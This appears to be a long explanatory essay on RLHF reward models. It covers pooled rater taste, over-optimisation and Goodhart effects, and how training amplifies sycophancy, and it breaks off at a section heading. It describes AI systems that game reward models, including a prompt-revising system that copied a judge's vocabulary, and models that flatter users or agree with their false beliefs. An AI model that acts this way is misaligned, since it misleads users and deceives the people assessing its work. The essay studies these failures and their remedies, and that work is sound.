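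The experts did better in the fiction study's blind test, in at least one respect. The trained writers agreed moderately with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts (0.41, where 0 is chance), while lay readers hardly agreed at all (0.08), so the writers must have been responding to something in the text. This doesn't refute Alexander, since priests who had learned the same rules would also agree with one another. Many writers also lost confidence in their own judgement after learning from Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had preferred AI prose. One realised that they had been "looking primarily for just readability".

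In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Contra Everyone On Taste*, Alexander argues that "taste" mixes up several things, including immediate delight, novelty, command of an established style and political message. He wants at least some critics to judge blind, so they can discover when an unknown work is better than a famous one. The game designer Frank Lantz, whose reply Alexander discusses, objects that a work's meaning depends on who made it, when they made it and what it was responding to.

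Rating originality and enjoyment separately would help, whichever ratings are right. A project could ask trained writers whether a story is original and lay readers whether they enjoyed it, and report both results. If it has to train on a single score, someone must still decide how much weight to give originality relative to enjoyment.

### One taste for everyone

Even Hume did not expect his ideal critics to agree on everything. He wrote that a man may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty, and the historian Tacitus at fifty. He called such preferences innocent and saw no standard that could decide between them.

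This leads to an objection to any pooling of taste. If people like different things, a new panel's combined judgement is still a compromise, and optimising for it yields the lowest common denominator. On this view, hiring editors and talent scouts as raters would not help if their judgements were still combined into one score.

Suppose how much you like an output is the sum of two parts that vary equally, one shared by everybody and one personal to you. If a developer draws 10 outputs and keeps the one with the highest average rating, it will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the shared part and, on average, no better than the mean on the personal part. If the developer had chosen by your own ratings, you would have gained 2.2 on the same scale. With 10,000 outputs, you would gain 3.9 from the group's ratings and 5.4 from your own.

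"Lowest" is therefore too strong here, because you still do much better than with an output picked at random. But the gap between what suits the group and what would have suited you grows from 0.6 to 1.6 as the search becomes more intensive. The outcome is worse if people's tastes have little in common, or if the scoring method favours a compromise that nobody ranks first, as a Borda count can.

The fiction study is consistent with the objection. Fine-tuning taught each model one author's style without using ratings, and both groups liked the result better than prose from general-purpose chatbots. But this is weak support, because the books also gave the models far more good prose to learn from.

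### Several acceptable answers

Pooling can also hide that people would have accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia. A rule that keeps only the most popular answer will teach a model that the other is worse.

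To see how often a prompt has more than one acceptable answer, researchers took topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as whether private companies should use Malay, and had three language models respond to each prompt. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, gave a reason, and could accept all three answers or none. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants for each prompt. On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. The researchers call the acceptable answers that a single-winner rule would discard "hidden consensus".

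The 79% shows that people accepted a lot of answers, but not that particular answers had reasoned support. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, any given answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and at least two answers would have won one on 80% of the prompts.

The written reasons are better evidence of that. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it gave them realistic options.

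Keeping one winner per prompt also distorts how popular the answers seem. Answers labelled A won on 57 prompts and those labelled C on only 14, although majorities approved of A on 79 prompts and of C on 73. Tie-breaking may explain some of this gap, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

Pairwise comparisons make the problem harder to see, because a rater who has to choose cannot record that both answers are fine. A 60–40 split between two answers that everybody accepts looks the same as a 60–40 split in which each side finds the other's choice unacceptable. A reward model gives the less popular answer a slightly lower score, whereas a single-winner rule would discard it. Under strong optimisation, that small difference is enough to make the trained model almost stop writing the less popular answer, as in the example of the two Reddit summaries.

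Chua and colleagues point out that recruiting more varied raters won't solve this problem if the same rule then selects one winner. Sometimes a better answer can solve it. For example, a reply about independence can give both dates. Accommodating both views is harder when the user wants a decision, a poem or a particular tone.

### A separate target for each user

Gârbacea proposes learning what each user wants instead of looking for one reference group. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled result will be direct with everybody, while a personalised one can satisfy both groups. She calls this a Pareto improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses. She reports that personalised models do 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, where personalisation ought to help most.

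The most obvious drawback is that one person supplies very little data. Suppose a user picks the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, so it takes roughly 100 comparisons to be fairly sure that the user prefers short answers, and that is only one of many preferences. Gârbacea replies that a model can learn from a few examples, or use information from similar users. Using similar users is sensible, but it brings back a pooled judgement from a smaller reference group, and someone has to decide which users count as similar.

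Flattery is a more serious worry. A contractor reading a stranger's conversation doesn't enjoy the model's praise for the stranger's business plan the way the plan's writer does. Pooling also cancels some of the reward for agreeing with people, because raters with opposite opinions want to hear opposite things. Training on one user's approval removes both protections. Gârbacea warns of related dangers, including persuasion tailored to a person's weaknesses, filter bubbles, and users who become so comfortable with their current values that they never reconsider them. She argues for letting people inspect and delete what the system has learned about them, and for continuing to show them views they don't share, but she does not test these remedies.

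Personalisation also gives no shared standard for answers that affect other people. For example, the landlord may be delighted with the threatening letter. Gârbacea therefore proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone, length and level of expertise can vary freely, but value-laden and sensitive topics need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety information and harm to third parties must follow the same rules for every user.

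This division is reasonable, but style and accuracy sometimes overlap. Gârbacea treats preferences for confident assertions and for acknowledged uncertainty as equally legitimate. But if the evidence on a drug's side effects is mixed, an answer that leaves out the uncertainty to suit the user is less accurate. Someone has to decide where style ends and accuracy begins, and that decision has to hold for all users. Gârbacea would leave such boundaries to a transparent public process whose results people can challenge, but someone would still have to choose whose judgements count in that process.

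## How optimisation widens the gap between score and quality

Whichever people are asked, a reward model only predicts their judgements, and some of its predictions are wrong. The error may be small on a typical output, but an algorithm that searches for high scores returns the highest-scoring outputs. An output can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual warning about this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Quality may still rise, but more slowly than the score, or it may stop rising or fall. The law doesn't specify which of these will happen, as that depends on the kind of errors in the score.

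### Selecting the highest score

In the simplest case, an output's score is its quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality and follows a bell curve centred on zero. The error covers everything in the score apart from quality, including leftover noise from the raters and the reward model's own mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality also follows a bell curve, with mean μ, an output with score s has an expected quality of

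$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = \mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Suppose outputs average 5, quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5. Two thirds of the variance in scores then comes from quality, so an output that scores 8 has an expected quality of 5 + 3 × ⅔, or 7, and one that scores 11 has an expected quality of 9. The first is overrated by 1 point on average and the second by 2. This happens because we chose these outputs for their high scores, and positive errors raise scores. The reward model is no less accurate about high-quality outputs than about others.

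So the gap widens as the algorithm searches harder, but quality keeps rising. A developer in this position would get lower quality than the scores predicted, but would still do best to search as hard as possible. Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell in their experiments, and concluded that real errors must break at least one of these assumptions.

### Errors with heavy tails

The bell curve is one assumption that can fail. The 2023 forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why its shape matters. If quality and error both follow a standard bell curve, an output that scores 10 might have 5 points of each, or 10 points of error and no quality. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because extreme values of a bell curve are so rare that two moderately high values together are much more common than one extreme value.

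If the probability of a value x instead falls off more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + |x|)³, ten points from one source and none from the other is about 35 times as likely as five from each. In heavy-tailed distributions like this one, extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality does not, nearly all the very highest scores come from huge errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), prove that in this case average quality returns to that of an output picked at random as the required score rises without limit, an outcome they call catastrophic. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no ceiling, average quality instead rises without limit.

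Both results assume that the error is independent of quality. Under that assumption, as the forum post notes, the selected output is never worse on average than a random one. Heavy-tailed errors can remove all the benefit of searching, but searching lowers average quality only if the errors favour worse outputs.

### A rare output with too high a score

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example of such harm. A model can write three outputs:

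| Output | Chance of writing it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third output has a lot of. The proxy works very well on ordinary outputs. If we draw two outputs at random and they differ, it picks the better one about 92% of the time, whereas the InstructGPT reward models predicted a contractor's choice only about 70% of the time. The proxy's weakness on the third output would also be hard to notice, because only about 39 of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs would compare that output with one of the others.

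Gans shows that strong enough RLHF makes the model write the third output almost every time, which lowers average quality from 0.743 to 0.4. The intermediate stages are easier to follow with best-of-n, where the third output wins whenever it appears among the n draws, with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The second wins only if all n draws produce it, and the first wins in all other cases.

| Draws (n) | First wins | Second wins | Third wins | Average proxy score | Average quality |
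|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, selection mostly replaces the second output with the first, which is a large improvement. By the fourth draw, the second output has almost disappeared, and further draws mainly give the third output more chances to appear. With 19 or more draws, the results are worse than with no selection. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the results were still improving.

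### What people thought of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with human judges in 2020. They trained a series of models to summarise Reddit posts, all against the same early version of their reward model but with different KL penalties, so some moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with ones written by people.

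Light optimisation made the summaries better. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell further behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. Labelers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons (the 66.9% mentioned earlier is for summaries of news articles). That is a lot of disagreement, but random labelling errors would only add noise to the relationship between score and preference, and could hardly reverse it.

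The researchers printed eight summaries from a model they had optimised to a KL divergence of 250. One, of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and continues with a row of question marks, a complaint about harm to his fitness, and some swearing. The summary of a post about a broken fridge is much the same, with a landlord who stubbornly postpones the repair. Six of the eight contain the word "stubbornly". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, which may be part of why the reward model scored them too highly.

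All eight over-optimised summaries end with some form of "please" or "help", and another of the researchers' tests suggests why. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the version with the added question higher 65.7% of the time. It had probably learned from other forums that good summaries often end with a request for advice. This error does little harm in ordinary summaries, but the pleas look like an extreme form of it.

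The researchers' final models had KL divergences of only 14 and 18, and people preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones. Over-optimisation also happens with scores that aren't learned. When the researchers used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, a metric based on word overlap, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

### Measuring the rise and fall

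Plotting such curves precisely takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

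They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the number of draws as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In the first formula, α is the rate at which the gold score initially rises, and β determines how quickly that rise slows to a stop. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The parameters α and β play similar roles in the second formula, but the researchers don't expect that formula to be accurate very close to the starting model. Each method has its own values of α and β.

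With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-6 gains about 0.8. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) = 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws. By 60,000 draws it has fallen to 1.16. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually, because a logarithm grows slowly.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment up to 60,000. The formula fitted the new data well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to the data they already had.

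Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved proxies of every size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at about the same distance.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues also found that, at equal average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

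Gao and colleagues suspect that two kinds of error explain the formulas. Ordinary noise in the scores would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the bell-curve case, and α would capture this effect. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall, and so β, mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

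The gold judge is itself a model, though, and one example shows why that matters. The researchers gave the language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and let a small proxy choose among its answers:

| Draws | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | Something about a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

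The gold score doesn't follow the average curve on this question (the researchers warn that single questions often don't), and it is higher for the pothole than for the standard answer, the sponge. The formulas measure how a small model's scores diverge from those of a larger model of the same family. The larger model's judgements are also always consistent, because the researchers recorded whichever answer it scored higher as the winner. Human raters are less consistent, and they can approve things they don't really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between ratings and intentions, which would add to the one they measured.

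### How much searching the comparisons can support

More data made the proxies safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. Raters supply M comparisons, and the trained model must stay within a KL divergence of K from the starting model. The average gain in quality is then at most

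$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two terms in the minimum are separate limits. A model that has moved only a distance K can't favour the best answers strongly enough to gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. The data sets the other limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In this idealised setting, the comparisons provide no information about any other answer. The most anyone can do is find the best of those 2pM relevant answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

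If one answer in a hundred is relevant to a typical prompt, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Comparisons (M) | Largest possible gain | KL divergence at which the limits meet | Best-of-n with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | 5.3 | n ≈ 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 | n ≈ 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 | n ≈ 54,000 |

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and scores that come within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when K and M are large, so the growth rate can't be improved much. Their practical rule is to let K grow in step with the logarithm of pM. A smaller K gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, this means drawing candidates roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify drawing ten times as many candidates, for a gain of about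 0.6σ.

The researchers tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies on different amounts of this data. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

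The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence that they follow √(ln M), since plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fits dropped to about 95%, and ln M did slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy. With larger proxies and clean labels, √(ln M) fitted better in the tests.

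The rule for K is less well supported than the law it comes from. The researchers fitted the height of each peak, not the number of candidates at which it occurred. They also found each peak by consulting the gold judge, which a developer with real users doesn't have. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and reward models are useful because they do learn something about answers that were never compared. The rule is best read as advice about proportions, meaning that a developer who collects ten times as much data should not search a thousand times as many candidates.

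### Imperfect scores that do no harm

The theorem sets a ceiling on quality, but it doesn't prove that quality falls once the model passes the recommended distance. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, quality never falls. Each answer's score in that construction is its expected quality given all the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets the average score, however impressive it looks. The answers the algorithm selects therefore have, on average, exactly the quality that their scores predict, and harder optimisation can stop helping but can't lower quality. If the proxy in Gans's example had scored outputs this way, the third output, on which it had little data, would not have won. Neural networks don't score this way by default, and usually extrapolate from their training data.

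A score can be wrong about every output without causing harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every true score leaves the ranking intact, so best-of-n still picks the best candidate. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that the search can reach.

Sometimes the score rises while quality stays the same. Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompt, which raised a judge model's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

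A decline can also be temporary. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found four possible patterns for methods like best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. For an example of recovery, suppose quality follows a standard bell curve and one output in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake, whatever its quality. The best of 100 draws has an average quality of about 2.3, because usually none of them is overrated. The best of 3,000 averages only 0.9, because the top scorer is nearly always one of a handful of overrated outputs. But a million draws contain about 1,000 overrated outputs, and the top scorer is the best of those, with an average quality of 3.2. This recovery requires mistakes that affect good and bad outputs alike. In Gans's example, the overrated output is always the worst one, and quality never recovers.

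### Limits on optimisation pressure

The standard way to keep optimisation from going too far is a KL penalty. In Gans's example, a penalty weight of 0.04 gives an average quality of 0.86, slightly better than best-of-4, while a weight of 0.005 gives 0.55. The weaker penalty produces the higher proxy score, so developers can't use that score to choose the weight.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

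Stopping early works if someone measures quality independently of the score, for example by asking people to compare the model's outputs with human-written ones, as Stiennon and colleagues did. It prevents quality from falling after the peak, but it doesn't raise the peak or remove errors that the model has already begun to exploit. In Gans's example, the best stopping point is n = 4, where the third output already appears four times as often as it did without selection.

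Both methods assume that outputs close to the starting model are safe. That is roughly true in Gans's example, because the starting model rarely writes the overrated output and has to change a lot to write it often. If the starting model had written it half the time, a KL limit would hardly have prevented optimisation from making it more common.

Heavy-tailed errors make a KL limit fail in another way, as Kwa and colleagues prove. Suppose that the error in a score exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above 100,000 then occur once in 10 billion answers. A model that produces them once in 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.001, because few answers have changed, and its average quality is almost the same. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, the same change would require a KL divergence of about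 500,000.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores of ordinary chatbot answers looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If a chatbot gave the highest-scoring string they found as 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search every possible string, however, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even if outputs with extremely high scores exist, training may not find them. An upper limit on the score prevents this failure, but not the one in Gans's example.

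A more direct remedy is to have raters compare outputs from the optimised model and retrain the reward model on the results. In Gans's example, raters would soon see the third output often enough to correct its score. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises quality by an amount proportional to ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, and expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

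To catch reward-model errors without asking more people for judgements, a developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest one. If one of three models gives the third output 0.64 and the other two give it 0.50, its average is 0.55, so the first output ranks higher with 0.62. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

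An ensemble of reward models, like an average of people's ratings, cancels only the mistakes its members make independently, such as those caused by different random starts or data samples. If most raters rate answers higher for agreeing with them, every reward model in the ensemble will learn to do the same.

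## Biases that raters share: agreement, length and confidence

Even if a reward model gave every output exactly the average score that the reference group would give it, a search for high-scoring outputs could still turn up ones that the raters overrate. Averaging does not remove errors that most raters make in the same direction.

The best-studied bias that raters share leads to sycophancy, which means putting agreement with users or flattery ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers also suspect that raters favour long answers and confident ones, though the evidence on length is mixed.

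### How a slight preference becomes a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. It counts an answer as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false belief the user has stated or implied. In one prompt, a user who thinks muscle can turn into fat without exercise asks whether it can. An answer that confirms the belief gets A = 1, and one that corrects it gets A = 0.

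As before, RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score r by a factor $w = e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The researchers prove that

$$\text{increase in the share of agreeing answers} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, w)}{\mathrm{E}[w]}$$

Both the covariance and the average are calculated over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger factors than correcting ones. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic if agreeing answers are more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall.

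Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about muscle 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means that only 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. With β = 1, the factor is 1.65 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.104. Dividing it by the average factor, 1.13, gives a rise of 9 percentage points in the share of agreeing answers, to 29%. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 97%.

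The product, here 0.2 × 0.8, is largest when the starting model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is sure of the facts hardly changes. This is true under light optimisation, but knowing the answer gives little protection under strong optimisation. If the model agrees only 0.1% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to just 0.16%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 13%.

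Under light optimisation, the theorem reduces to a simple test, the mean-gap condition. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, the increase is about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times (\text{average score of agreeing answers} - \text{average score of corrections})$$

so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong optimisation the averages matter less than the very highest scores, and the direction can change. Suppose half of the answers agree and all of these score 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which explain the point unusually well, score 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average. With β = 2, their share rises from 50% to 55%, but with β = 0.5 it falls to 15%, because training has found the excellent corrections. A few irresistibly flattering answers could have the opposite effect.

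The researchers prove a similar theorem for best-of-n, in which an answer's rank among the model's answers takes the place of its score.

### How the gap gets into the scores

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the log-odds of their choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. If 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in every such pair, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

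Agreeing answers can win most votes and still score lower on average than corrections. Suppose they get 60% of the votes in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so corrections score higher. When raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores can favour corrections even when the average log-odds favour agreement. The researchers show that this can't happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

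Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because they find it kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and think the answer is correct. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness.

A rater who wants to be kind will favour opposite answers to users with opposite beliefs, so neither collecting prompts nor hiring raters from both sides of a debate cancels this bias. A varied panel does help with the second reason, because a misconception that only some raters share has less effect on the average. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then holds whatever mistaken belief the prompt expresses. They have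 not tested this, but it is a reason to be cautious about using a product's users as the reference group.

Working conditions might also give raters a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could make raters prefer, for instance, emotionally soothing answers. Raters under the same strain would agree with one another, so checks on agreement wouldn't reveal the bias. The paper sets out predictions and a plan for testing them, but has no data yet.

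### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from a user to questions with known answers. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

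They then gave the prompts to a different language model, without telling it to agree or to correct, and used best-of-n to choose among its answers. As the theory predicts, the chosen answers became more sycophantic as n grew on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on prompts where it had favoured correction.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But it sorted the prompts using answers that another model had written to instructions, so the experiment still shows that a gap measured on artificial answers predicts what happens to natural ones.

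The figure of 30–40% is less certain. Answers written to support the user may also have been longer or more encouraging, and the experiment did not control for either. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The experiment also can't show that raters caused the gap, since a small reward model may be unable to identify the correct answer. On most prompts the scores favoured correction, so optimising for them doesn't always increase sycophancy.

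### A penalty for agreeing

The theory also suggests a repair. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here m₁ is the average factor w among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the muscle example, λ is 0.5, equal to the raters' bias, and the penalty returns the share of agreeing answers to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. It should therefore disturb the other effects of training as little as possible.

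They did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a similar term. In practice, a developer would need one penalty for all prompts, because separate penalties would take a lot of work to set and might not carry over to new prompts. The developer would also need to know which beliefs are false and have a program that detects agreement. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer only implies it, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. The penalty also does not reduce the starting model's own sycophancy, which is 20% in the example.

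### What 50,000 votes reward

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of raters. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in the quality of their judgement, but its study is large, covering 51 models and 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person talked to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them, then compared the models. There was a clear winner in 50,769 of the votes.

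Prolific divided some of these wins into two kinds. In a "taste win", the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery. In a "cheap win", the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins. Most votes were of neither kind, and surface qualities decided less than a tenth of the contests.

Prolific also estimated how much each quality helps an answer win. The odds ratios below are for an answer that scores one standard deviation higher than its rival on that quality. An odds ratio of 1 means the quality makes no difference.

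| Quality | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

(The last column converts the within-model figures.) People rewarded flattery, but less than substance, and did not reward length. The reward for sycophancy stayed the same after Prolific controlled for how well the answer achieved the user's goal.

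A language model scored the conversations for these qualities. If both the model and the rater missed an error, the study would have counted the answer as effective, so it may overstate how often raters prefer substance. Prolific's sycophancy score also covers unearned praise, which differs from agreeing with a false belief, so its results can't confirm or refute the 30–40% figure.

### Why pooling inflates the reward for flattery

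Unlike the pooled estimate, the within-model estimate adjusts for how strong each model is in general. Suppose model S beats model W in 60% of contests because it is more engaging, S gives the more flattering answer 80% of the time, and flattery has no effect on votes. The more flattering answer still wins 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), an odds ratio of about 1.27. But S wins 60% of contests whether its answer is the more or less flattering one, so looking at those two groups separately shows no reward for flattery.

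Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to such differences between models. It says the cause is weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but those would make the pooled estimate too low, because flattering models would lose more often. Pooling inflates the estimate only if the models that win for other reasons are also more flattering on average.

Prolific warns that a developer who trains on pooled votes will optimise for a flattery bonus more than twice its real size. This could happen if the answers came from many models and the reward model couldn't separate flattery from the winning answers' other strengths. In the standard procedure, raters compare answers from a single starting model, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

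Even an effect that small matters, because training amplifies it. An odds ratio of 1.12 corresponds to a score gap of 0.11. If one answer is one standard deviation more flattering than its rival, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against that rival by about three. The same advantage in substance multiplies them by about 12. A model can get both increases by adding praise to a good answer.

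### A drift that no ranking can show

If all developers trained their models to flatter more, a leaderboard would not reveal it. Suppose two models have Bradley–Terry scores of 1.4 and 1.0, so the first wins 60% of their contests. Both developers then release new versions that flatter more, which raises each score by 0.11. The new scores still differ by 0.4, so the first developer's model still wins 60% of the time. If the old versions stay on the board, the new ones will beat them more often, which will look like progress.

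Prolific also ranked the models after removing the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unsupported confidence. This ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one, so sycophancy hardly affects which model comes first. The correlation would be just as high if every model had become more sycophantic by the same amount.

Detecting a shared drift requires measuring flattery itself. Prolific measured it and found no sign of a drift, as newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones (the correlation with order of release was about 0.01). However, the share of contests decided by surface qualities rose over time, from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more near-ties that flattery can decide.

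### How much of a vote anyone can predict

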